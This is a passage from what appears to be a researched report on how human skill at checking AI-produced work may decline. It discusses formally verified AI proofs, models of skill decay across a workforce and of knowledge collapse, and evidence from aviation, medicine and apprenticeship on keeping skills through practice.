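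About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, explains that people still have to read the theorem's statement in Lean and decide whether it matches the paper's claim. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false if it covers all natural numbers.

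People would discover that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound proof checker. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a proof based on an argument Fermat knew. The proof would be valid, but a careless reader would think it established the whole theorem.

Something similar has happened with OpenAI's papers, though without deception. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper, for example, sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

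Reading the statement of a formally proved theorem can be a large job. The company Axiom used dozens of AI agents to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof has about 43.1 million lines of code. According to the Xena blog, anyone who wants to be sure what it proves would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

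The working proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that was too broad would add extra groups to the list, leaving the theorem true but weaker than it should be.

People also have to run the code and trust the checker. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the blogger could check it only after Anthropic provided access to a 96-core machine. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. Dealing with these problems takes computing power and software skill more than experience in writing proofs.

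### The five experts on OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI submitted its proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, to five experts. They included David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the Millennium Prize problem on the theory. The proof establishes that the quantum version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions, which is half of that problem. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

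In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were checking the definitions in the Lean code against the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the code itself against the written argument.

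The five experts found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean could not have detected this, because nothing in the code was wrong. The experts wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, which a proof checker doesn't check either.

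The review shows that people can judge a proof they did not produce and perhaps never could have. To see that a theorem is too weak, however, they have to know what would count as the genuine object and which lesser objects could be mistaken for it. The five experts acquired that knowledge over long careers in theoretical and mathematical physics, so the case doesn't show whether someone could acquire it without doing such work.

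### Which work needs practised judges

A test reduces the need for human judges most when it covers everything people want from a result. The tests for a sorted list, a pair of factors and a formal proof all come close. People then have to judge only whether the test checks for the right thing, and a small group can do this for a proof of any length. They may still need as much expertise as before, because if the computer checks a proof of the wrong statement, the result doesn't establish what people wanted to know.

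For most software, tests can show that a program gives the right output only in the cases someone thought to check, so developers who treat passing tests as proof of correctness will miss the others. Organisations can leave routine checking to automated tests and AI critics, but they still need practised programmers to decide what to test, especially where a failure would be serious.

For questions with a definite answer but no such test, as in much of science, AI critics can help most by pointing to a specific error that a trained person can confirm. Fewer experts could then check more work. The debate experiments give little reason to replace those experts with non-experts, who were still wrong more than a third of the time with the best voting method.

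Practised judges are needed most where the worst error is an omission whose effects appear late or never. A scan report that misses a bleed, a contract that lacks a necessary clause and a sales analysis that ignores holidays can all look complete.

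## A model of how evaluation skill declines in a workforce

Nobody has tracked a profession's evaluation skill through twenty years of work with AI, but a simple model can show how forgetting, retirement and weaker training would add up, and which of them matters most. The equation below is an untested illustration devised for this report, with made-up inputs.

Take a profession that stays the same size, and set its average evaluation skill at the start to 1. Each year, the people who stay lose a little skill, and they lose more if they hand more of the work to AI. A few people leave, and the same number of newcomers arrive with whatever skill their training gave them. In symbols:

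E(t+1) = (1 − r)(1 − δd)E(t) + r·m

E(t) is average skill in year t, and r is turnover, the share of people who leave each year. The decay rate δ is the share of their skill that people would lose in a year if AI did all the work, and d is the share of work delegated to AI. Newcomers' skill, m, is on the same scale as E and is best read as the level they reach once trained, because the equation doesn't include any improvement after joining.

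Suppose 3 percent of the workforce is replaced each year, so r is 0.03 and the average career lasts about 33 years. Suppose also that AI does half the work and that full delegation would reduce people's skill by 2 percent a year, so δd is 0.01. Newcomers reach half the level at which the veterans started, so m is 0.5. After one year, average skill is 0.97 × 0.99 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 0.975. It falls to 0.79 after 10 years and 0.65 after 20. It eventually settles at 0.38, which is below the newcomers' 0.5 because they also lose skill after they join.

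| Assumptions | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly decay, newcomers at 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 1% yearly decay, newcomers at 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| No decay, newcomers at 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 1% yearly decay, newcomers at half the current average | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0 |

If newcomers are trained to the same standard as the veterans once were, average skill still declines, but only to 0.76 in the long run. To hold the average at 1, newcomers would have to reach 1.32, about a third better than the veterans at their best.

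In the last row, newcomers learn from the people already there and reach only half the current average (m = 0.5E), so each generation has worse teachers than the one before. Skill falls by about 2.5 percent a year, halves in about 28 years and never levels off. But after ten years, skill is only 0.01 below its level in the case that settles at 0.38, so a decade of testing might not show which of the two paths a profession was on.

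A half-life of 28 years happens to match the rate at which the list of herbal remedies in the Mòcheni Valley shrank, and it falls between the two Tsimane' half-lives of 21 and 66 years. This doesn't confirm the model, because its inputs are assumptions. If newcomers reached 80 percent of the current average and nobody forgot anything, skill would take about 115 years to halve. With 10 percent turnover, 2 percent decay and newcomers at half the average, it would take about ten years.

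### What the simple equation leaves out

In the equation, veterans and newcomers are equally likely to leave, so newcomers make up 46 percent of the profession after 20 years. If veterans always left first, newcomers would make up 60 percent, and average skill would fall faster.

The equation also assumes that employers replace everyone who leaves. If they stopped hiring, weaker newcomers would no longer pull down average skill, which would still be 0.82 after 20 years. An employer that tested its remaining staff might therefore see little wrong, even though only 54 percent of the original workforce would be left to do the checking.

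The model's least realistic assumption is perhaps that the delegated share is fixed. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a person delegates more work when AI does it better than they do. A programmer who gets 80 percent of tasks right has reason to do the work herself if her AI system gets 75 percent right. If a few busy months of heavy AI use bring her down to 74 percent, she has reason to delegate, even though the AI has not improved. She then practices less, and the gap widens. An equally skilled colleague who was less busy during those months might never begin this decline.

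People may also learn from working with AI, as the customer-service agents seem to have done. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) includes this possibility for workers who are less skilled than the AI. They learn by staying involved in AI-assisted cases and by working alone when the AI fails, and they lose skill when the AI is working and the firm leaves the task to it.

If learning and forgetting are equally strong in this model, they balance at an engagement level of 1/(1 + π), where π is the AI's failure rate and engagement is measured from 0 to 1 (full involvement). A worker whose AI fails half the time must therefore stay 67 percent engaged to maintain their skill. The required level rises to 91 percent if the AI fails one time in ten, and to 99 percent if it fails one time in a hundred. Bainbridge similarly concluded in 1983 that the most reliable automation may need the most investment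 in its operators.

The newcomers' skill also depends on who teaches them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who work beside an expert and end up with that expert's skill. Suppose ten novices learn from two experts, one with a skill of 1 and the other with 0.6. If seven work with the better expert and three with the weaker one, the novices' average skill is 0.88. If automation leaves the better expert needing only four novices, and the other six work with the weaker one, the average falls to 0.76, even though no entry-level jobs have disappeared.

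Automation can have the opposite effect in Ide's model if it saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI better fits the case where juniors are displaced, but notes that nobody has yet tracked where those juniors go.

### How many errors reach the user

Patients and customers are affected by the errors that checkers miss. The number of missed errors depends on how many the AI makes and what share of them the checkers catch. If an AI system makes 50 errors and its checkers catch 80 percent of them, 10 get through. If a better system makes 20 errors and less skilled checkers catch 60 percent of them, 8 get through. Patients and customers are slightly better off in the second case, even though the checkers are much worse at finding errors.

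In this example, the share of errors that people miss has doubled, from 20 to 40 percent, so the AI has to make fewer than half as many errors for the user to gain. The remaining errors must also be no more harmful than the old ones. If each does 25 percent more damage, the 8 errors do as much harm as the 10 did.

The errors that remain as an AI improves may also be harder to find. Suppose 30 of the original 50 errors were easy and checkers caught them all, while the other 20 were hard and checkers caught half, which gives the same detection rate of 80 percent. Now the AI stops making the easy errors. Equally skilled checkers still catch 10 of the 20 hard ones, so 10 reach the user, as before. The detection rate has dropped to 50 percent without anyone losing skill. If the checkers do get worse and catch only 40 percent of the hard errors, 12 reach the user, more than before the AI improved.

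A manager therefore can't use a falling detection rate as proof of deskilling, or a falling number of complaints as proof that checking works. To measure skill, the manager would have to test people on errors of the same difficulty each time.

People also choose how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide how much to delegate and how much effort to spend on verification based on their own interests, which differ from the institution's. Workers who are bad at verifying can rationally delegate too much, leaving the institution with worse work than it got before AI. For some workers, a better AI system makes this more likely. The improvement from 10 missed errors to 8 is therefore not guaranteed, even if the AI makes many fewer errors.

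### Henrich's model of skill loss in small populations

The workforce equation does not explain why newcomers might fall short. One possible reason is that copying an expert is hard, and a small group has too few learners to make up for the mistakes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed this idea to explain what happened in Tasmania.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that its people then lost a series of useful skills, probably including how to make bone tools and cold-weather clothing. One site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago it had one for every fifteen, and about 500 years later it had none. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north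 had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse, but a few get lucky or try something new and surpass the expert, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far the typical copy falls short of the expert, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich chose for the copies. A larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner, but the benefit grows slowly, with the logarithm of N.

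Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel, which gives a critical population size of e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, the group needs about 616 learners. If it is 8, because the skill is harder to copy, the group needs about 1,674. A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would slow the improvement of the easier skill and make the harder one decline. Henrich uses this difference to explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools improved slightly while their bone tools vanished. His own example of a complex skill has a ratio of 9, for which the formula gives a critical size of about 4,550, so 4,000 learners would be slightly too few, though he describes such a group as still slowly improving.

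Because Δz depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, falling numbers are only a modest concern for a large profession. Halving the number of learners lowers Δz by 0.69β, and a 19 percent drop, equal to the relative fall in young workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 revision, lowers it by only 0.21β. Any increase in α lowers Δz by the same amount. If trainees see the finished work of a senior colleague and an AI system but not the reasoning behind it, they could copy the skill less well even if the profession hires just as many of them. Falling numbers are a more serious concern in a speciality so small that a few unfilled posts would halve the intake.

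### Experiments and criticisms of Henrich's model

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi) counts five experiments from four research teams in which larger groups did better. In one, people in groups of 2 to 16 watched demonstrations of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, then made their own. Designs were less likely to deteriorate in the larger groups. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi) found a similar benefit in an experiment where 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles. But *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the arrowhead and net data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

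*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the main experiment against the model, in which 543 students built paper planes, most of them in chains of eight "generations". When each student saw one plane from the previous generation, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres over the chain. When students saw two or four planes, flight distance did not clearly change, even though the best plane they saw was better than the single plane shown to the others. They copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

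Derex and Mesoudi object that the students had to spend a fixed time on every plane, whereas Henrich's learners concentrate on the best one. Fay and colleagues had done this deliberately, to separate the effect of group size from that of choosing whom to copy. The experiment isn't a fair test of Henrich's whole model, but it does show that access to more examples doesn't always help. A trainee with four supervisors may learn less than a trainee with one good supervisor.

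Students who each built eight planes alone improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the best chains. They had far more practice than students in the chains, who built one plane each, so the comparison is weak evidence about copying. The result does fit an objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) that people can make up for the loss of gifted learners by practising more.

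Vaesen and colleagues mainly object that Henrich's result depends on everyone copying the best person. In simulations where people copy a parent or the most common behaviour, group size does not affect skill, and where they copy someone at random, group size matters only within a certain range. Field studies suggest that children in small societies often learn from their parents. Henrich knew of such studies but doubted their methods.

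Evidence from real toolkits is mixed too. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts complex tools better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a conclusion that more than two-thirds of tests had failed to support the population-size hypothesis. Derex and Mesoudi reply that many of these tests use the wrong population figures because they treat groups as isolated even though the groups exchange ideas with their neighbours.

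The model is still useful for separating poor copying from a shortage of learners, but neither 616 nor any other number from the formula is a reliable minimum size for a profession.

### The knowledge-collapse model

Henrich's model assumes that learners always try their best. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens if AI gives people a reason to stop trying.

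Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish general knowledge, which everyone can share, from knowledge of one person's situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to know both how shares differ from bonds and how much risk they can personally tolerate. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a good decision needs both kinds of knowledge, and that knowing the situation is worthless without general knowledge. For example, knowing all of a patient's symptoms doesn't help a doctor treat a disease that nobody understands.

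People learn about their own situation because it helps them, and this adds a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own system, but if she writes up the solution, others can use it. People ignore this benefit to others when they decide how much effort to put into learning. In the basic model, AI advises people on their own situations and adds nothing to general knowledge. General knowledge also goes out of date as diseases, software and markets change.

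If X is the stock of general knowledge, it changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + new knowledge) + drift

In an invented example with a stock of 5, new knowledge of 5 and a drift of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the stock stays at 5. If AI leads people to halve their effort, so that they add only 2.5, the stock settles at about 3.9. This drop falls short of a collapse, but the danger is that with less general knowledge, people gain less from learning about their own situation, so they cut their effort again and the stock falls further.

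Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people respond to a change in the reward for effort. If that reward falls by 10 percent, people cut their effort by 10 percent at an elasticity of 1 and by about 34 percent at an elasticity of 4. Acemoglu and colleagues show that below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. Above 4, a society can keep a high level of general knowledge only if it starts with enough; otherwise the level slides towards zero. More accurate AI raises the amount needed at the start, and beyond a certain accuracy, every society ends up at zero.

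People's long-run welfare therefore rises at first as AI gets more accurate and then falls, under a mild technical condition. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent the collapse by making the AI's advice less accurate, first withholding it until general knowledge has recovered and then permanently limiting its precision. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare. This seems much more practical, since it is hard to imagine a health ministry ordering worse advice for patients.

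*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption is already false in mathematics, where AI systems have proved hundreds of new results. Acemoglu and colleagues cover this case in an extension of their model, in which AI produces some general knowledge without human effort. The stock of general knowledge then can't fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. In another extension, people can partly separate the two kinds of learning. If contributions to general knowledge grow only with the square root of effort, collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

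In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the generations in the model never overlap, so there are no elders to pass on what they know, and argues that including them would change the main results about stability. Elders would certainly keep some knowledge in circulation after the young stopped making an effort. But if the young never learned, they would have little to pass on when they became elders, so their presence might only delay a collapse.

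The best evidence that something like this is happening is a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on the programming site Stack Overflow, which both papers discuss as an effect of AI. The decline fits the model because programmers who get an answer from a chatbot leave no public record for others. But it doesn't show that programmers know less, since some will have learned from the chatbot's answer.

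Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, and nobody has measured the elasticity of effort on which the result depends. They suggest that this elasticity is lower in medicine, where everyone has to complete years of training whatever AI can do. If so, a collapse is less likely among doctors than in occupations anyone can enter. AI advice in the model is sometimes inaccurate, but nobody has to find the errors, so the model is relevant to oversight only through the general knowledge that checkers would need.

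### Where the comparison with ecological knowledge breaks down

Delegation of professional work to AI can spread far faster than the changes that eroded plant knowledge in Tsimane' villages. Villagers reported 1 to 3 percent fewer plant uses each year, as roads, schools and shops gradually changed their lives. At the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, AI was writing about 90 percent of code changes within a year. Cohort replacement is still slow, however. At 3 percent annual turnover, replacing half a profession takes 23 years. AI systems and the jobs around them will probably have changed so much by then that the equation's ten-year figures deserve more attention than its long-run ones.

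Professions also keep records. A village without written records loses a remedy when the last person who knows how to prepare it dies, but a hospital that loses its experts still has textbooks and thousands of old scans, along with the patients' eventual diagnoses. Such records make a complete loss of skill much less likely and relearning easier. But Ide points out that people usually need practical experience to interpret written instructions and adapt them to a real case. Records also become outdated. If programmers stop writing up new bugs, most of the archived solutions will eventually be for software nobody runs.

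Unlike the tablets that replaced bark remedies, AI can also teach the skill it replaces. A chatbot can explain why a piece of code fails, for example. Good teaching would raise m in the equation, perhaps above 1. If m reached 1.2, the long-run level would be 0.91 instead of 0.38. The trials with hints and guided tutors suggest that AI can avoid most of the harm to learning, but they give less reason to expect newcomers to be a fifth better than their predecessors.

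An overseer's task can also change with each new AI system, because the new system makes different errors, whereas villagers who stop gathering a plant could in principle go back to the same plant in the same forest. Losing the ability to spot a mistake that AI no longer makes does no harm while the AI is working, but it would matter if people had to take over. Overseers can also become less competent without forgetting anything, which a single number for skill can't represent. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

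Finally, most ecological studies measure what people know about plants, not skilled judgement. Of the 75 papers that Aswani and colleagues analysed in detail, only four were about crafts and skills, and two of those had ambiguous results. The ecological record is good evidence that a community can lose knowledge while its elders still have it, but we can't use it to estimate a yearly rate of skill loss for radiologists or programmers.

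### Which inputs anyone has measured

| Input | Value in the examples | Evidence from work with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover, r | 3% a year | Employers could take it from their records; 3% is a guess |
| Delegated share, d | 50% | Known for code at some companies, rarely elsewhere |
| Decay under full delegation, δ | 2% a year | No yearly rate for evaluation skill |
| Newcomers' skill, m | 0.5 | Short trials only; no results for people who trained with AI from start to finish |
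| Detection rate | 80%, then 60% | Small studies at one point in time |
| Elasticity of effort | Above or below 4 | None |

The decay rate is the hardest workforce input to estimate. Retention studies mostly tested beginners on physical tasks, and the colonoscopy studies of doctors working with AI have conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues cite other studies that report weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and "intuition rust" among people who use AI. Even if all of these effects are real, we would still need to measure how much skill people lose in a year.

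Hümmer and colleagues asked participants the same questions over six months. The share who felt confident about verifying simple problems fell from 100 to 86.4 percent, which they interpret as an erosion of verification competence. In a group of about 22, that is a drop of three people. The figure also measures confidence, which might fall because people have become more realistic about what they can check.

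The best figures for the newcomers' skill come from trials that lasted minutes or hours. Nobody knows, for example, whether the programmers who used AI to learn a new library would have caught up after a month of using it. Values of 0.5 and 1 for people who have completed years of training are therefore both guesses.

Which guess matters more depends on how far ahead one looks. Tripling the yearly loss, δd, from 1 to 3 percent lowers average skill after ten years from 0.79 to 0.66, while raising newcomers' skill from 0.5 to 0.8 increases it only from 0.79 to 0.87. In the long run, however, average skill is proportional to newcomers' skill, so if newcomers learn half as much, the profession ends up with half the skill, whatever the yearly loss.

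## Apprenticeship and required practice in skilled occupations

An employer can try to change two of the model's inputs: how fast people lose skill and how much newcomers learn. Pilots, surgeons and nurses follow rules meant to slow skill loss, and apprenticeship is the oldest way of helping newcomers learn. Trials support some of these practices, while others rest mostly on common sense.

### Flying by hand

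To keep their skills from decaying, airline pilots practise in simulators at fixed intervals, and on some ordinary flights they switch off the automation and fly by hand.

Under *§ 121.441*, a US rule reproduced by LegalFix, airline captains must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and, within every six, take either a check or an approved simulator course. Crew who miss their checks or recurrent training become unqualified and have to retrain, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Because every airline captain takes the checks, there is no unchecked group to compare them with, and nobody seems to have tested whether six months is a better interval than three or nine.

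The US regulator, the FAA, recommends but does not require hand-flying with passengers on board. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless "validated scientific evidence" supports them. The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious about long stretches of manual flight. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) reports that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible.

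Pilots may not practise manual flying even where the rules allow it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, in which respondents mentioned pilots' fear that the airline's flight-data monitoring would record an imprecise approach. Less experienced pilots also tended to practise less, although they have the most to learn.

Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2003) ran the best trial of required practice in flying, using light aircraft, and reported it in *Effectiveness of Personal Computers to Meet Recency of Experience Requirements*. They gave 106 volunteer pilots a proficiency check in flying by instruments alone, then randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had two practice sessions of about 1.8 hours each over the next six months, and the fourth did no instrument flying. Everyone then took a second check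 in the aircraft.

| Practice during the six months | Pilots | Passed first check | Passed second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground training device | 27 | 48% | 70% |
| Personal computer with flight controls | 27 | 41% | 59% |
| Aircraft | 26 | 42% | 46% |
| None | 26 | 38% | 31% |

Less than four hours of practice made a clear difference, and practice on the ground worked at least as well as practice in the air. The gap between the aircraft group and the group without practice was only four pilots, which could be due to chance.

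A rule that counts repetitions can leave many people below the standard it is meant to protect. All 106 pilots met the legal requirement for recent experience when they started, yet only 42 percent passed the first check. The requirement was six instrument approaches and a holding pattern every six months, with no minimum standard for how well the pilot flew them. Among the pilots who had let their qualification lapse for more than a year and had just regained it in a training device, only 37 percent passed in the aircraft.

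Repeated drills can also become too familiar. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) compared predictable with unpredictable training in a simulator. According to PsyPost, the 20 airline pilots learned manoeuvres in an unfamiliar aircraft, and those with unpredictable training handled throttle and airspeed better in a surprise situation. An overseer who always practises on the same cases might likewise learn those cases rather than the skill.

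### Minimum case numbers in surgery and screening

Some medical rules set a minimum number of cases. England's breast screening programme expects each reader to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while US law requires 960 over two years, less than a tenth of the English rate. Both countries use mammograms to look for the same disease, so at least one of these minimums is probably far from ideal.

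A 2011 study of 120 US radiologists by Diana Buist and colleagues found that those who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms and found about the same share of cancers. In 2002, John Birkmeyer and colleagues compared surgical death rates in US hospitals. After removal of part of the pancreas, 16.3 percent of patients died in the hospitals that did the fewest such operations, compared with 3.8 percent in those that did the most. For surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, the figures were 1.7 and 1.5 percent. Volume seems to matter most for rare and difficult operations.

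These comparisons don't prove that practice causes the better results. Good surgeons attract more patients, and a busy hospital may also have a better intensive care unit. The Netherlands provides somewhat stronger evidence, because it concentrated pancreatic surgery in fewer hospitals. The in-hospital death rate after the main operation fell from 9.8 percent in 2004 to 5.1 percent in 2009. But there was no control group, and surgical care may have improved for other reasons over those years.

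A minimum caseload mainly burdens patients, who have to travel further, and small hospitals, whose staff lose what practice they had. It maintains a skill only if the cases it counts require that skill. A radiologist who confirms an AI tool's marks on 5,000 mammograms has met a target of 5,000, even if she has searched none of them unaided. Hospitals that use such tools would need to count unaided readings separately.

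### Short refreshers for resuscitation

Hospital staff may go months without needing to resuscitate a patient, and many renew their CPR certificate only every two years. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Robert Anderson and colleagues had hospital staff practise CPR on manikins at different intervals, in short sessions at work with feedback. After a year, 58 percent of those who had practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26 percent of those who had practised every three months, 21 percent of those who had practised every six months and 15 percent of those who had practised once a year.

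This trial is some of the best evidence that required practice counters skill decay, because only the interval between practice sessions differed by design. But the final results include only 26 people from the monthly group, compared with 46 to 48 from each of the others. If less motivated people were more likely to drop out of the monthly schedule because it was more demanding, the benefit of monthly practice would look larger than it is. The trial also measured performance on manikins, not patient survival.

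If a session takes ten minutes, monthly CPR practice takes each person two hours a year. This practice is easy to provide because the skill is quick to perform, a manikin can stand in for the patient, and a machine can measure the depth and speed of compressions. Practice at finding a missing clause in a contract has none of these advantages, since somebody first has to write a realistic contract and decide what is wrong with it.

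### Apprenticeship and unwritten judgement

Refresher training is for people who once had the skill. Many of them learned it through apprenticeship, which therefore acts on failure to learn and, over time, on cohort replacement.

A trainee surgeon first watches, then closes the wound, then does a simple part of the operation while the senior surgeon stands ready to take over. As the trainee improves, the senior surgeon moves from the table to the next room, and eventually is only available by phone. Medical educators call this graded responsibility. Trainees get much more feedback on their judgment this way than by watching, because they have to decide when to stop or call for help and then find out whether they were right.

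Some of what trainees learn is hard to write down. *SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and AI, gives the example of a clinician's judgement at the bedside. The best-known demonstration is the sociologist Harry Collins's study, in the early 1970s, of physics laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found no team that had succeeded from published descriptions alone. The teams that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though contact wasn't always enough. Builders often didn't know which details mattered, so they weren't necessarily keeping secrets when they left some out.

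The clearest sign that training has a lasting effect comes from obstetrics. David Asch and colleagues (2009) examined 4.9 million deliveries in New York and Florida by 4,124 doctors from 107 training programmes. They ranked the programmes by how the patients of their former trainees fared. Major complications occurred in 13.6 percent of deliveries by doctors from the bottom fifth of programmes, against 10.3 percent for the top fifth. The doctors' scores in licensing examinations did not explain the gap. Better programmes may still attract trainees who are better in ways the examinations don't measure, and the study doesn't show which part of the training mattered.

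Graded responsibility itself has less evidence behind it. In a 2018 randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital, Kathleen Finn and colleagues had senior physicians either join junior doctors on their daily rounds or leave them to do the rounds alone. There were 91 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the closer supervision and 108 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. First-year doctors spoke less when the senior physician was there, and junior doctors felt less autonomous. The trial found no clear harm from less supervision, but it didn't follow the junior doctors to see whether they became better doctors.

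Apprenticeship takes up senior people's time, and surgery tends to take longer with a trainee. Employers have accepted this partly because they needed the trainee's labour. When they no longer need it, trainees can end up with less teaching, as Beane found in robotic surgery.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the software assigning tasks should track each junior's progress and choose work just beyond their current ability. AI would provide help at first, such as a template, and gradually withdraw it. They have not tested this, but the trials of guided tutors and hints give some reason to think it would do less harm than ready-made answers.

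Tsim and Gutoreva leave more of the decision to the learner, who must judge which tasks suit AI and which are "non-negotiable", meaning a human expert should teach them. This is a weak point in the scheme. Tsim and colleagues themselves cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95 to 98 percent overestimated how well they had taken a history or examined a simulated patient. A supervisor would probably judge this better.

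### The Ise shrine and the Navy's sextants

In two well-known cases, people practise skills they could do without for years. Such cases are weaker evidence than trials because nobody can observe what would have happened without the practice, and because we hear more about traditions that lasted than about those that failed.

Every 20 years, carpenters at Ise in Japan build new copies of the main shrine buildings beside the old ones, which they then take down. Craftspeople also remake more than a thousand treasures, including textiles and swords. The custom dates from 690, and the most recent rebuilding was in 2013. A carpenter can take part as an apprentice in his twenties, do skilled work in his forties and direct others in his sixties, so the interval keeps at least two generations of experience on the site. Preservation alone would not require rebuilding this often, because the wood would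 last longer than 20 years.

The 2013 rebuilding cost about 55 billion yen, so few employers could copy the method. The tradition was also interrupted during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the main shrines went more than 120 years without a full rebuilding, so nobody who worked on the next one had seen the last. Historians think that details of the design have changed over the centuries, but carpenters could still draw on records and on experience of other wooden buildings. Work on those buildings may have done as much to preserve the craft as the 20-year cycle.

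Between the late 1990s and 2006, the US Navy phased out most of its training in celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant. This method is accurate to a mile or two, while satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres. The Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to officers in 2011 because of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites, and the Naval Academy followed in 2015.

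The Navy could revive celestial navigation because the skill had been lost only recently and only in part. Textbooks and almanacs were still in print, and international rules still required merchant officers to learn the method. The Academy's first new students received only about three hours of instruction, enough to understand the principle but hardly enough to become good at it. The Navy restored a course, but it is much less clear how many of its officers could cross an ocean with a sextant.

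### Deliberate practice

How people practise may matter as much as how often. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for exercises designed to improve a particular part of a performance, with feedback and repeated attempts. Ordinary work rarely qualifies, because people at work do what they can already do reliably. In 1993, Ericsson and two colleagues compared three groups of ten violinists in Berlin. By age 18, the best group had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the good group for 5,300 and future music teachers for 3,400. Ericsson argued that such differences in practice largely explain what people attribute to talent.

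Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 88 studies. They estimated how much of the variation in people's performance was associated with differences in their deliberate practice.

| Field | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

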